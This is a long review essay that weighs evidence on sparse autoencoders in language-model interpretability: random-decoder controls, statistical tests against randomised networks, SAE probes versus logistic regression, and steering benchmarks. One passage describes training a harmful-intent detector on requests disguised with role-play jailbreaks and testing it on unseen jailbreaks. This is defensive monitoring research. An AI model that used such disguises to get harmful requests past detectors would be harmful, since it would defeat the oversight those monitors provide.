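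### How much the controls could learn

None of the three controls removes everything the SAE learned. With a frozen decoder, training still shapes the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. Interpretability and probing scores depend only on when features are active, so good scores don't show that random directions mean anything. They show that a feature can follow a recognisable concept while its decoder direction stays arbitrary, which matters for steering because steering relies on that direction.

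The better frozen decoder is also only partly random, because Korznikov and colleagues drew its directions from a distribution with the same covariance as the model's activations. This control therefore starts with some information about what the trained model computes.

The soft-frozen decoder did best overall, and it has the most room to learn. A cosine of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by 37 degrees. Let $w$ be the random starting direction and $y$ some useful direction at right angles to it. The rule permits

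$$v = 0.8\,w + 0.6\,y,$$

which has a cosine of 0.6 with $y$. Activations in this model have 2,304 dimensions, and in a space that large two random directions typically have a cosine of only about 0.02. So a soft-frozen direction can end up almost thirty times closer to $y$ than a random direction would be.

Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that the soft-frozen decoder can reach a given target, meaning line up with it exactly, is below $10^{-315}$. The calculation doesn't cover the partial alignment just described, so it doesn't support their conclusion that the control's performance "must" come from nearly fixed random directions.

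Their own tests with stricter limits suggest that letting the directions turn modestly matters a great deal. When they required a cosine of at least 0.95, which allows a turn of up to 18 degrees, the SAE explained 0.691 of the variance and scored 0.681 on editing. With the directions completely frozen, it explained 0.430 of the variance and scored 0.562. Allowing turns of up to 18 degrees closes about three fifths of the gap to the fully trained SAE in explained variance and about three quarters of the gap in editing. These fractions are rough because editing scores vary by several hundredths between runs.

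The result fits the part of their account they call lazy training, in which an SAE can do well while its directions stay fairly near their starting points. In one SAE, explained variance had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most directions had barely moved. But directions that have moved slightly are not random, and the difference between the soft-frozen and frozen decoders partly reflects the effect of those small movements.

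They did compare trained SAEs with completely untrained ones in a smaller experiment on CLIP, a model that relates images to text. This is the cleanest control in the paper, but it has the least precise measurement, since they judged each feature by looking at the images that activated it. Some trained features in two of the four layers showed clearer concepts, while many in the other two layers were ambiguous.

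### Is the metric or the method at fault?

A trained SAE and its control can score alike either because the SAE learned nothing useful or because the score doesn't measure what it learned. To tell which, Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data with known features. These features were a fixed set of 3,200 directions, and each data point was a vector of 100 numbers made by adding some of them together, 20 on average. The researchers counted a direction as recovered if some SAE feature had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it.

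When all directions were equally common, two leading designs explained 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. When some were much more common than others, as in real models, the designs explained 71% of the variance and recovered 7% and 9% of the directions, nearly all of them among the most common. A design can therefore reconstruct the data well while finding almost none of the right directions. The data leave out correlations between features, a limitation the researchers acknowledge.

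This looks like a fault in only some versions of the method. According to the abstract for *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* on ICML's 2026 website, three of four designs failed in this way. The exception was TopK, which allows a fixed number of active features for each input. It also outperformed the others on a separate artificial benchmark with correlated features.

On Gemma's real activations, however, TopK's advantage over its frozen controls was no larger than the other designs'. Korznikov and colleagues infer that its success was an artefact of the artificial data. But TopK may also recover true features better in Gemma, in which case scores that fail to separate it from its controls are poor measures of recovery. The experiment can't show which explanation is right because nobody knows Gemma's true features.

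The paper's conclusion shifted towards the metrics. The February abstract ends with the claim that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". The abstract on the ICML website concludes from the artificial data that strong reconstruction alone doesn't guarantee that an SAE has recovered meaningful features. A later version of the paper recommends that anyone proposing a new SAE train all three controls alongside it, use several random seeds and interpret the gap on each metric separately, without a single pass or fail. The evidence supports the later wording better than the original, since the trained SAEs usually did beat their controls. The controls still don't settle whether an SAE is useful in practice, because it can beat a frozen control and lose to a simple probe or steering method.

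### The dead salmon and statistical tests

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (December 2025) places these controls in a wider argument about statistics. Its title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and analysed the scans with methods common at the time. They found regions of the fish's brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. A scan contains so many small regions that some will pass a significance test by chance, and the analysis hadn't corrected for this.

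The paper repeats the demonstration on 300 film reviews from IMDb, using the language model BERT with random weights. Several components of the model's activations correlated with whether a review was positive, with significance at the usual 5% threshold. A probe also predicted sentiment better than chance on reviews it was not trained on.

The two results have different causes. Correcting for the number of tests should remove the correlations, as it did for the salmon. The probe's success may be genuine, because the words of a review convey its sentiment and a random network can preserve some of that information. The presence claim "the activations contain information about sentiment" could therefore be true, but it would be a mistake to credit the network's training for the probe's success. The paper treats this as a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made from it, which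 no correction for multiple tests can fix.

Its proposal is to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the network the explanation is supposed to answer, which kinds of explanation they considered and how they measured error. They would then report the remaining error and their uncertainty, and test the result against an explicit alternative. A simple test of this kind applies the same method to $R$ randomised copies of the network. If $s$ is the score for the trained network and $s_r$ the score for copy $r$, then

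$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{r : s_r \ge s\}}{R + 1}.$$

With 19 copies, the trained network has to beat all of them to reach $p = 0.05$. This test takes little compute for a linear probe but much more for SAEs, because each copy needs its own autoencoder. Korznikov and colleagues report 12 hours per SAE on one high-end GPU, so 19 copies would take more than nine days.

Besides fully random weights, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* suggests other controls, such as randomising a single block of the network, rotating a layer's activations at random or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each control tests a different claim. For instance, a random transformer that keeps its trained embeddings can show whether an SAE feature reflects anything beyond the embeddings, while an early checkpoint can show whether the feature appeared before the model learned the relevant task.

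The paper calls beating a random network a low bar. In its probing experiments, comparing against a random network removed some false discoveries and substantially reduced the size of other effects. An explanation that passes this test still has to be compared with other explanations of the same trained network, and a random control can't show which of them is right.

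## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines: detecting concepts

A trained SAE usually beats a copy with frozen random parts, but someone who wants to detect harmful prompts can also label some prompts and train an ordinary probe on the model's activations. An SAE probe is a classifier that uses a few SAE features as input instead. If those features match the concepts the model uses, an SAE probe might need fewer examples or work better on unfamiliar text. In 2024 Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic reported that SAE probes did slightly better than ordinary ones on a synthetic dataset about biological weapons.

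In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (ICML 2025), Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) detect concepts better than simple baselines, and found no consistent advantage across 113 datasets. They chose a practical task because nobody can check an SAE directly against a language model's true features.

### The datasets and the classifiers

Each dataset consists of texts labeled with the answer to a yes-or-no question. Some questions are simple, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player or whether a sentence contains the phrase "living room". Others are hard, such as whether a headline ran on a newspaper's front page or whether one sentence follows logically from another. The main experiments used layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and SAEs Google had already released for it, with roughly 16,000, 131,000 or a million features.

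To build an SAE probe, Kantamneni and colleagues ran the activation at a text's last token through the SAE. Let $z_i$ be the strength of feature $i$. They kept the $k$ features with the largest values of

$$\bigl|\,\overline{z_i}^{\,\text{yes}} - \overline{z_i}^{\,\text{no}}\,\bigr|,$$

where the bars are averages over the training texts with each answer, and fitted a logistic regression to those features alone. They used $k=16$ for probes that a person could read and $k=128$ for better performance. Five baselines worked on the raw activation:

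- logistic regression;
- logistic regression on the activation's main directions of variation (PCA regression);
- nearest neighbours, which copies the labels of the most similar training texts;
- XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees;
- a small MLP.

Each classifier's score was its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random "yes" text above a random "no" text. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect classifier scores 1.

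### The quiver of arrows

Kantamneni and colleagues compared two sets of methods, the five baselines alone and the same baselines plus SAE probes. For each set, they trained every method, picked the one that did best on validation data (labelled examples held back from training), and ran only that method on the test data. The difference between the two test scores measures how much the SAE probes added. They call this the "quiver of arrows" test, with each method as an arrow.

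Suppose four of the methods gave these results on one dataset:

| Method | Validation AUC | Test AUC |
|---|---|---|
| logistic regression | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| nearest neighbours | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| SAE probe A | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| SAE probe B | 0.88 | 0.90 |

The practitioner without SAEs picks logistic regression and scores 0.89, while the one with SAEs picks probe A and scores 0.87, so having SAEs lowered the score by 0.02. A head-to-head comparison that used the SAE probe with the best test score, probe B, would have put SAEs ahead, 0.90 to 0.89. But nobody could have known to pick probe B without looking at the test answers. The more SAEs a researcher tries, the more likely it is that one of them beats the baseline on the test data by luck.

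The test can also favor SAEs more than a comparison of averages would. If SAE probes lost on 100 datasets and won clearly on 13, their average would look poor, but a practitioner who could identify those 13 from validation data would still benefit from using SAE probes on them.

The weakness of choosing a method by its validation score is that each extra SAE probe is another chance for an overfitted method to score highest. Kantamneni and colleagues acknowledge this, and report that SAE probes also scored lower than the baselines when they compared average test scores directly. They had used test scores to narrow down which SAEs to try, which if anything helped the SAEs. But they chose layer 20 because the baselines did best there, which may have favored the baselines.

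### Results by condition

The researchers expected SAE probes to do worse than the baselines when data was plentiful and balanced, because an SAE's reconstruction is imperfect and some information is lost before it reaches the probe. They hoped that in harder conditions a short list of meaningful features would make up for this loss.

| Condition | What they varied | Comparison | Result for SAE probes |
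|---|---|---|---|
| standard | nothing; up to 1,024 training examples | quiver | chosen on 14 of 113 datasets; slight loss on average |
| scarce data | 2 to 1,024 training examples | quiver | no average gain at any size |
| class imbalance | 5% to 95% "yes" examples | quiver | no average gain at any ratio |
| label noise | up to half the training labels flipped | one SAE probe against logistic regression | no average gain at any level |
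| distribution shift | test texts of a different kind, 8 datasets | one SAE probe against logistic regression | often worse |

The quiver test needs validation data that resemble the test data. In the last two conditions they don't, because some validation labels are wrong or the test texts come from a different source, so the researchers compared a single SAE probe with logistic regression instead.

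In the scarce-data condition, practitioners with SAEs often chose them, but this is weak evidence of their quality. With very few examples, several methods score perfectly on validation, and the procedure broke ties in favour of SAEs. The smallest samples were therefore close to a direct test of SAE probes, and the probes still brought no gain. Results for the first four conditions were similar on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

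One feature shows how an SAE probe can fail on unfamiliar text. It was labeled "mentions of living rooms or parlors in houses or apartments", and it detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99. When the researchers translated the test sentences into French, the AUC fell to 0.64 because the feature didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A feature labeled as being about scientific experiments did slightly better on the French sentences. The label of the living room feature described a broader concept than the feature had learned, which was something about English wording.

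Probing improved slightly with newer SAE designs, but the trend across eight designs released between October 2023 and December 2024 wasn't statistically significant.

Kantamneni and colleagues call their study one data point, not a wholesale critique of SAEs. They also concede that even a model's true features might give a probe only a mild advantage. A commenter on Kantamneni and Engels's LessWrong post *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* (2025) argued that a concept may occupy a few features at one layer and be scattered at another, so testing a single layer hurts a probe limited to a few features more than one that reads everything. Someone replied that this could favour the ordinary probes but doubted that it made much difference.

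### Earlier wins against stronger baselines

Bricken and colleagues had read the whole text, not just the last token. For each SAE feature, they took its highest value anywhere in the text. They did the same for each number in the raw activation to make the baseline, although single numbers in an activation rarely stand for anything. Kantamneni and colleagues suspected that this baseline was too weak. They built a better one that learns two directions, $q$ to decide which tokens matter and $v$ to decide what to read from them:

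$$\sum_t \operatorname{softmax}_t(x_t \cdot q)\,(x_t \cdot v),$$

where $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$ and the softmax turns the scores $x_t \cdot q$ into weights that add up to 1.

SAE probes that read only the last token beat the baselines on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes could read the whole text, then fell to 8.7% when the baselines could too. The paper describes a random sample of 60 datasets, but the percentages match 1, 9 and 4 wins out of 46, so the changes involve only a handful of datasets.

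It is therefore plausible, but not proven, that the original win came from a weak baseline. Kantamneni and colleagues didn't have the biological weapons dataset, and SAE probes may be better on it. Gallifant and colleagues had also reported a positive result, with a method that read the whole text, reduced each feature to on or off, and used every feature in the SAE. Kantamneni and colleagues tried the on-off step with 128 features and found that it made SAE probes worse, but they didn't reproduce the full method.

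They examined their own promising results in the same way. In a dataset of human and AI-written text, the SAE feature that best separated the two responded mainly to punctuation. The AI texts tended to end with a full stop and the human texts with a space. This was a useful discovery about a flawed dataset, but the ordinary logistic regression probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when the researchers ran it over 2.8 million tokens of other text.

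In a dataset of sentences labelled as grammatical or not, one SAE feature responded to many ungrammatical sentences that were mislabelled as grammatical. A vote among three language models on 1,000 of the sentences contradicted a quarter of the labels. On the sentences with disputed labels, the feature matched the vote considerably more often than logistic regression. The two were about equally accurate over all the sentences, so the feature must have done worse where the labels were right. The researchers also found mislabelled sentences by looking at where logistic regression most confidently disagreed with the labels.

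Kantamneni and Engels report that early results repeatedly favoured SAEs, which they wanted to succeed, but that the advantage disappeared when they worked harder on the baseline. They still found SAEs much more convenient for inspecting datasets, because public tools already supply labels for the features. They also expect the baseline to miss a dataset flaw that is only the second or third most useful clue, since a probe gives one direction and an SAE gives many.

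### Harmful intent and Google DeepMind's decision

In March 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, of Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, posted negative results of their own. The team had released the Gemma SAEs that Kantamneni and colleagues used. The post isn't peer reviewed, and Smith and colleagues present it as a set of findings that didn't suit a paper. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both projects, so the two sets of results aren't fully independent.

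The task was to detect whether a user wants something harmful, even when the request is disguised. The training set of 4,046 examples mixed harmful requests from one public collection with harmless ones from another. The researchers wrapped some harmful requests in jailbreaks, such as a role-play scenario. They also made harmful-looking requests innocent, for example by asking only how many words the text contained. The out-of-distribution test had 3,850 examples and used other collections, two jailbreaks absent from training, and new innocent wrappers, such as a request to repeat the text in capitals.

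An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 out of distribution. The best single SAE feature couldn't fit even the training data. Probes with about 20 SAE features fit the training data and worked on new prompts of the same kind, but did distinctly worse out of distribution. The team had predicted the opposite, because a probe with few inputs has less room to pick up accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on chat data closed about half the gap.

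Restricting the probe to a few features was one cause, but the SAE had also discarded information that mattered mainly on unfamiliar kinds of prompt. A linear probe that the team trained on the SAE's full reconstruction of the activation scored 0.002 below the ordinary probe on familiar kinds of prompt and 0.048 below it out of distribution.

The comparison was unfair to SAEs in one respect. Early on, an SAE feature that responded to question marks separated the two classes well, because only the harmless collection contained questions. The team removed this and other accidental differences before the final experiments, which presumably helped the ordinary probe generalise. They doubt they would have noticed the problem with linear probes alone, though they think simpler methods could have revealed it.

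The baseline scored above 0.999, which also left SAEs almost no room to beat it on this task. This matters less because the team didn't require SAEs to do better. In the comments on the post, one team member wrote that a slightly worse score would have been acceptable, but that a large gap implied a failure to find the right concepts.

Smith and colleagues announced that they would give fundamental SAE research lower priority. They said the probing result alone wouldn't have justified this, and also cited the work of Kantamneni and colleagues, failures to make models forget dangerous knowledge, AxBench's negative results on steering, and known defects of SAEs. They kept SAEs as a tool, especially for exploring unexplained behaviour, and said they might return to the research if its core problems became easier to solve.

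The interpretability researcher Sam Marks objected to the inference from the experiment, arguing that even an SAE that split activations perfectly into human concepts might not give probes that generalise better. He thought the experiment tested whether classifiers generalise better when they depend on a few concepts, which isn't specific to SAEs. He would accept a test in which a person uses the features' meanings to decide which ones a classifier may rely on. Another commenter pointed out that the labels reflect people's concept of harm, while the model's may be slightly different and an SAE could have captured it correctly. This commenter suggested predicting the model's own behaviour, such as whether it will refuse.

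These objections defend the claim that SAE features reflect the model's own concepts, but they don't show that SAE probes are better detectors, which is what matters to someone monitoring prompts.

### Known and unknown concepts

The most developed answer came in June 2025, when Peng, Movva and colleagues argued in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts* that the negative and positive results concern different tasks. In detection and steering, the method has to act on a concept the researcher has already named. The aim of discovery is to find the concepts themselves, such as the features of a headline that predict how many readers click on it.

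Their best evidence is a study led by Movva on questions of this kind. The researchers trained an SAE on numerical representations of texts, selected the features that predicted the outcome, and had a language model describe each one. They used these descriptions as hypotheses. This method produced a larger number of statistically significant hypotheses than prompting a language model, topic models or counts of word sequences, and human raters found them more helpful.

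The other main example is work by Lindsey and colleagues on how a language model writes rhyming couplets. After a first line ending in "grab it", features for "rabbit" and for words rhyming with "it" were active before the model began the second line. This suggests that the model plans the rhyme, and interventions supported that interpretation. The finding is striking, but Peng and colleagues don't describe any other discovery method that failed to produce it.

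They also explain why an unreliable SAE might still be useful for discovery. Once a researcher has used a feature to form a hypothesis about headlines, they can label the headlines directly and test the hypothesis without the SAE. A feature that misses half the relevant headlines can still lead a researcher to the right idea, but a detector built on it would miss those same headlines.

Peng and colleagues accept that SAE probes lose to simple methods, and expect it, because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. But they narrow what SAEs are for. According to the DeepMind side of the discussion with Marks, the early hopes were to find unexpected concepts, to represent them crisply and ideally to break activations down completely. Peng and colleagues keep the first hope and don't defend the other two. Marks similarly conceded that anyone counting on an exhaustive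 and accurate decomposition would have to revise their views substantially.

Narrowing a claim after bad results is reasonable if the new claim can also fail. But Peng and colleagues based their distinction between known and unknown concepts on existing results, and it doesn't fit all of them. The punctuation flaw in the dataset of AI-written text was an unknown concept, and logistic regression also revealed it. Conversely, Kantamneni and colleagues mention a study in which suppressing SAE features worked better than baselines at stopping a model from writing regular expressions (search patterns used in programming), a concept known in advance.

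Peng and colleagues had made their position paper more cautious by the time ICML accepted it in 2026. The original title ended with "Not to Act on Known Concepts", which the new title, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, omits. They wrote in the first abstract that the distinction "cleanly separates" the results, but removed "cleanly" from the ICML abstract. They also acknowledge in the later text that SAEs may still prove useful for known concepts.

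Marks described a case that the division leaves out, in which a researcher may know which concept to act on but have no labelled examples that isolate it. In earlier work, he and his colleagues removed a biography classifier's reliance on gender by picking out gender-related SAE features by hand. An ordinary probe for gender would have needed labels. Someone later found that deleting gendered words from the text also worked well, and Marks accepts that the task was therefore easier than he had thought. He still believes that the general problem is real and that interpretability suits it. A respondent doubted that it would arise often, since researchers could put a lot of effort into collecting labels instead.

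### Later tests of the division

SAEs still detect known concepts less accurately than simple probes. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) compares them on artificial activations made from known features, so a mismatch between human concepts and the model's can't explain the gap. Ordinary probes, trained with labels on the 4,096 most common features, reached an average F1 score of 0.974, while the best SAE design reached about 0.88. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found. The paper attributes the gap to the limits of current SAE designs.

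The same pattern appears in physics. In *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026), a linear probe predicted errors in the model's direction estimates with an AUC of 0.925, but no single SAE feature met the paper's criteria for that task. The SAE did separate two kinds of detector activity that PCA merged into one component. This is a small point in favour of using SAEs for discovery rather than PCA, which also needs no labels.

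The 113 datasets have become a benchmark for comparing SAEs with their successors. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) tests a new method on them, using only the one or five most informative features, and treats performance close to that of the strongest SAEs as a success. Such a comparison can show that a new method performs as well as SAEs, but not that either is worth using in place of logistic regression. The score also distinguishes poorly among SAEs, since Korznikov and colleagues found that partly frozen SAEs score close to trained ones.

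SAEs have been tested against strong rivals less often for discovery, and they have done less well in those tests than the division suggests. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), which Nanda co-wrote, looked for differences between the outputs of language models. A hypothesis about a trait counted as valid if a language model judge confirmed that the trait was more common in one model's outputs by over 1%. When the task was to compare many models at once, SAEs produced valid hypotheses more often than two methods based on prompting language models. The rates were similar in the other three comparisons. The paper suggests that the prompting methods lose detail when they summarise or cluster many responses.

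Two months later, *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) compared hypotheses from an SAE and from a language model on the same kind of task, and found that the language model's were competitive in quality. Cost doesn't clearly favor either method. An SAE has to be trained before it can be used, but *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* reports that its SAE method was more cost-effective than the methods based on language models.

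## Sparse autoencoders against simple baselines: steering outputs

An SAE feature that loses to a probe at detecting a concept might still be good for steering, because steering requires a direction that makes the model produce the concept, not just one that responds to it. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, ICML 2025) compared SAEs with prompting, fine-tuning and several learned steering directions on hundreds of concepts, and SAEs came near the bottom. Zhengxuan Wu and Atticus Geiger, who both worked on the paper, had earlier defended DAS. Two replies have since reported much higher scores for SAEs after selecting the features differently.

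### Concepts, methods and ratings

AxBench takes its concepts from short descriptions of the features in Google's Gemma SAEs. The descriptions come from Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing SAE features, and language models wrote most of them. Wu and colleagues sampled 500 descriptions for each of four layers: layers 10 and 20 of Gemma 2 2B, and layers 20 and 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Typical concepts are "references to rental services and associated equipment" and "terms related to root in mathematical contexts".

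This choice helps SAEs because every concept in the test already has a feature labelled with it, while a concept that a user brought might not. But it hurts them if an automatic label is wrong, because the SAE method then steers towards the wrong thing, while the other methods learn from the label itself.

For each concept, GPT-4o-mini wrote 72 responses that contained it, and the researchers added 72 ordinary responses from the model they wanted to steer. These examples cost less than a cent per concept. The main methods were:

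- **Prompting:** GPT-4o-mini writes an instruction to bring in the concept, and the experimenters put it before the user's question.
- **Fine-tuning:** training on the responses that contain the concept, either by changing all the weights, by adding small trained matrices to them (LoRA), or by training small edits to the activations (LoReFT).
- **Difference-in-means:** the method Arditi and colleagues used for refusal, applied here to responses with and without the concept.
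- **SAE:** steering along the decoder direction of the labelled feature.
- **ReFT-r1:** the researchers' own new method, which learns one direction per concept for both detection and steering.

The steered model then answered ten instructions from AlpacaEval, a public collection of user requests, at 14 different strengths. GPT-4o-mini rated each response 0, 1 or 2 on three questions: whether it contains the concept ($C$), whether it relates to the instruction ($I$) and whether it is fluent ($F$). The overall score is the harmonic mean,

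$$\frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}.$$

Ratings of 2, 1 and 2 give a score of $3/(0.5+1+0.5) = 1.5$. A zero on any rating makes the score zero, so a model gets no credit for repeating the concept endlessly or for answering perfectly without mentioning it. Five of the ten instructions were used to choose the best steering strength for each concept, and the reported score comes from the other five.

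### The scores

| Method | Average | 9B, layer 20 | 9B, layer 31 | 2B, layer 10 | 2B, layer 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| prompting | 0.894 | 1.075 | 1.072 | 0.698 | 0.731 |
| LoReFT | 0.741 | 0.777 | 0.764 | 0.701 | 0.722 |
| full fine-tuning (20 concepts) | 0.676 | – | – | 0.637 | 0.714 |
| LoRA | 0.615 | 0.602 | 0.580 | 0.637 | 0.641 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.543 | 0.630 | 0.401 | 0.633 | 0.509 |
| difference-in-means | 0.239 | 0.322 | 0.158 | 0.297 | 0.178 |
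| SAE | 0.165 | 0.191 | 0.140 | 0.177 | 0.151 |
| SAE, feature chosen with the examples | 0.157 | 0.186 | 0.143 | 0.166 | 0.132 |
| linear probe's direction | 0.098 | 0.108 | 0.099 | 0.095 | 0.091 |

A response with no zero ratings scores at least 1, so an average of 0.165 means that at most 16.5% of the SAE-steered responses avoided a zero. At least five in six received a zero for the concept, the instruction or fluency. No response can score more than 2, so at least 45% of the prompted responses avoided a zero.

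Prompting, fine-tuning and difference-in-means did better than SAEs, consistent with the paper's subtitle, *Even Simple Baselines Outperform Sparse Autoencoders*. But SAEs did better than several other simple methods, including steering with the direction of a linear probe. Difference-in-means also had only a modest lead over SAEs, winning 58.7% of concept-by-concept comparisons, with ties counted as half a win.

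Wu and colleagues developed one of the methods they tested, ReFT-r1, and some of them had also developed LoReFT. GPT-4o-mini wrote the training examples and the steering prompts and then rated the results, which could favour methods trained on its writing. But the linear probe was trained on the same examples and did worse than SAEs. ReFT-r1 did much worse than prompting, so a preference for their own method can't explain the main result.

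In the row for SAEs with a feature chosen from the examples, the feature is whichever one best separated responses with the concept from those without it, regardless of its Neuronpedia label. Choosing features this way raised the AUC for detecting concepts from 0.695 to 0.917, but the steering score fell slightly. A feature can therefore detect a concept well and still be a poor way of producing it, which may help explain why the SAEs steered poorly.

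Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the low SAE scores are partly due to the automatic labels, which tend to describe single words and miss more abstract concepts. They suggest testing whether better labels would raise the scores.

### Features that respond and features that act

The first reply, *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, May 2025), argues that researchers had been choosing features by the wrong property. Neuronpedia's labels mostly describe the text that activates a feature, but steering depends on what the feature does to the output.

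They measure the two properties separately. Both measures start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction would promote most if the model read it straight into its output layer, a technique called the logit lens. The *input score* is the share of the feature's most strongly activating tokens that are among these 20. For the *output score*, the experimenters run the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," while greatly amplifying the feature. They take the highest-ranked of the 20 tokens and compute

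$$P = \left(1 - \frac{r}{|V|}\right)p,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank among the model's predictions, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ over a run without the amplification. It takes a single extra run of the model and needs no examples of the concept.

A feature in layer 8 of Gemma 2 2B activates on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. Steering with it had no visible effect at moderate strengths, and at high strength the model wrote "school school school", as if continuing from "primary". A feature for hair in layer 22 has an input score of zero and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at the right strength led the model to write about a girl whose hair was a mess. Features in early layers tended to resemble the "primary" feature, and those in late layers tended to resemble the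 hair feature. Few features scored highly on both measures.

In their first experiment, Arad and colleagues found that removing features with low output scores made steering more successful, while removing the same number at random did not. This test is partly circular, because they measured success by how often a feature's 20 logit-lens tokens appeared in the steered text, and the output score already measures whether amplifying the feature makes one of those tokens likely. AxBench, which they ran on Gemma 2 9B, is a better test because a judge checks the steered text for the concept in the feature's Neuronpedia label.

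| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, as published in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| SAE, output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, as published | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoRA, as published | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| prompting, as published | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which holds relative to the published SAE scores: the scores rose by a factor of 2.9 at layer 20 and 3.4 at layer 31. But their rerun without a filter had already raised the scores. Relative to that rerun, the filter raised them by a factor of 1.9 at layer 20 and only 1.2 at layer 31. At layer 31, about three quarters of the rise over the published score therefore came from something other than selecting features.

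They suggest that the rerun scored higher because they sampled different instructions or because a language model is an unstable judge. Their appendix points to more specific causes. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge instead of GPT-4o-mini. They also matched the instructions to the type of concept, using maths problems for mathematical concepts, while AxBench used AlpacaEval instructions for every concept. A mathematical term is presumably easier to work into an answer to a maths problem than into one about holidays.

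AxBench takes the harmonic mean of each response's ratings and then averages the results. Arad and colleagues instead averaged each rating over a concept's five responses and then took the harmonic mean, which can never give a lower score and can give a much higher one. If one perfectly fluent response contains the concept but ignores the instruction, and another follows the instruction but omits the concept, AxBench scores both at 0. Averaging first gives 1 for concept, 1 for instruction and 2 for fluency, and a score of 1.2, although neither response met both requirements.

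These changes don't affect the comparison between filtered and unfiltered SAEs, which used the same setup, but they do affect the comparison with ReFT-r1, LoRA and prompting, whose scores come from the original paper. The claim that SAEs beat every other representation-based method at layer 31 rests on comparing their score of 0.470 under the new protocol with ReFT-r1's 0.401 under the old one. If the new protocol had raised ReFT-r1's score by even a fifth of the percentage by which it raised the unfiltered SAEs' score, ReFT-r1 would still be ahead. The paper also says that SAEs reach 90.7% of the best method's score at layer 20, but that percentage is relative to LoRA. ReFT-r1 scored higher than LoRA, and SAEs reach 86.7% of its score.

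The filter also drops any concept whose feature has a low output score, while the other methods had to attempt all 500. This is reasonable for testing whether some SAE features steer well, but someone who needs to steer towards a particular concept also has to know how often the filter drops one.

### Interpretability as a guide to steering

If the features that respond to a concept usually differ from those that produce it, an SAE with clearly interpretable features needn't be good for steering. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* on 90 SAEs, covering three models, five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored interpretability automatically, much as Korznikov and colleagues did, and scored steering with AxBench's ratings on 100 features per SAE.

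They compared the two rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in opposite orders, and got 0.298. This means that in a random pair of their SAEs, the more interpretable one is also better for steering about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The link was strongest among the sparsest SAEs, where $\tau$ was 0.54 with about 50 active features per token. It fell to 0.18 with 160 active features and was slightly negative with 520. Each of these three values comes from only 15 SAEs, and only the 0.54 is clearly distinguishable from zero.

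Wang and colleagues also propose selecting features by amplifying each one and measuring how much the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens rises or falls. Unlike the output score, this measure doesn't depend on which tokens the feature promotes.

| Selection | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
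| change in confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The output score raised the steering score by 70% to 80% on all three models, including one from outside the Gemma family, which independently supports Arad and colleagues. The new measure beat the output score by an average of 52.52%, according to the abstract. The average improvement in the table is about 30%, so the larger figure may be an average of percentages over individual SAEs, where a low starting score produces a large percentage. Wang and colleagues also tried several subsets of features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which inflates the result unless the final score comes from separate responses.

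The paper's most striking claim is that the correlation between interpretability and usefulness vanishes among the best steering features. The evidence is a $\tau$ of −0.07 between interpretability and the percentage *gain* from selecting features. If selection doubled every SAE's score, the gain would be unrelated to interpretability, but the final scores would be as correlated with it as before. The result therefore supports the weaker claim that interpretability doesn't predict which SAEs benefit from selection.

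Some methods rank features by how strongly their activations correlate with a behaviour, rather than by measuring each feature's effect. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) examines such methods and reports that taking only the top of the ranking is suboptimal. An SAE may split one concept over several features, and features whose directions resemble a probe's often steer about equally well. AxBench and both replies steer with one feature at a time, so their results may underestimate how well a group of features could steer.

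### Labels from Stack Exchange

In the second reply, *Steering LLMs?* (May 2026), Jørgensen and Hansen blame the labels. They replaced Neuronpedia's descriptions with tags from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users tag their posts with topics such as "baseball". They used 11 sites, from cooking to physics, and steered layers 17 and 32 of Gemma 2 9B.

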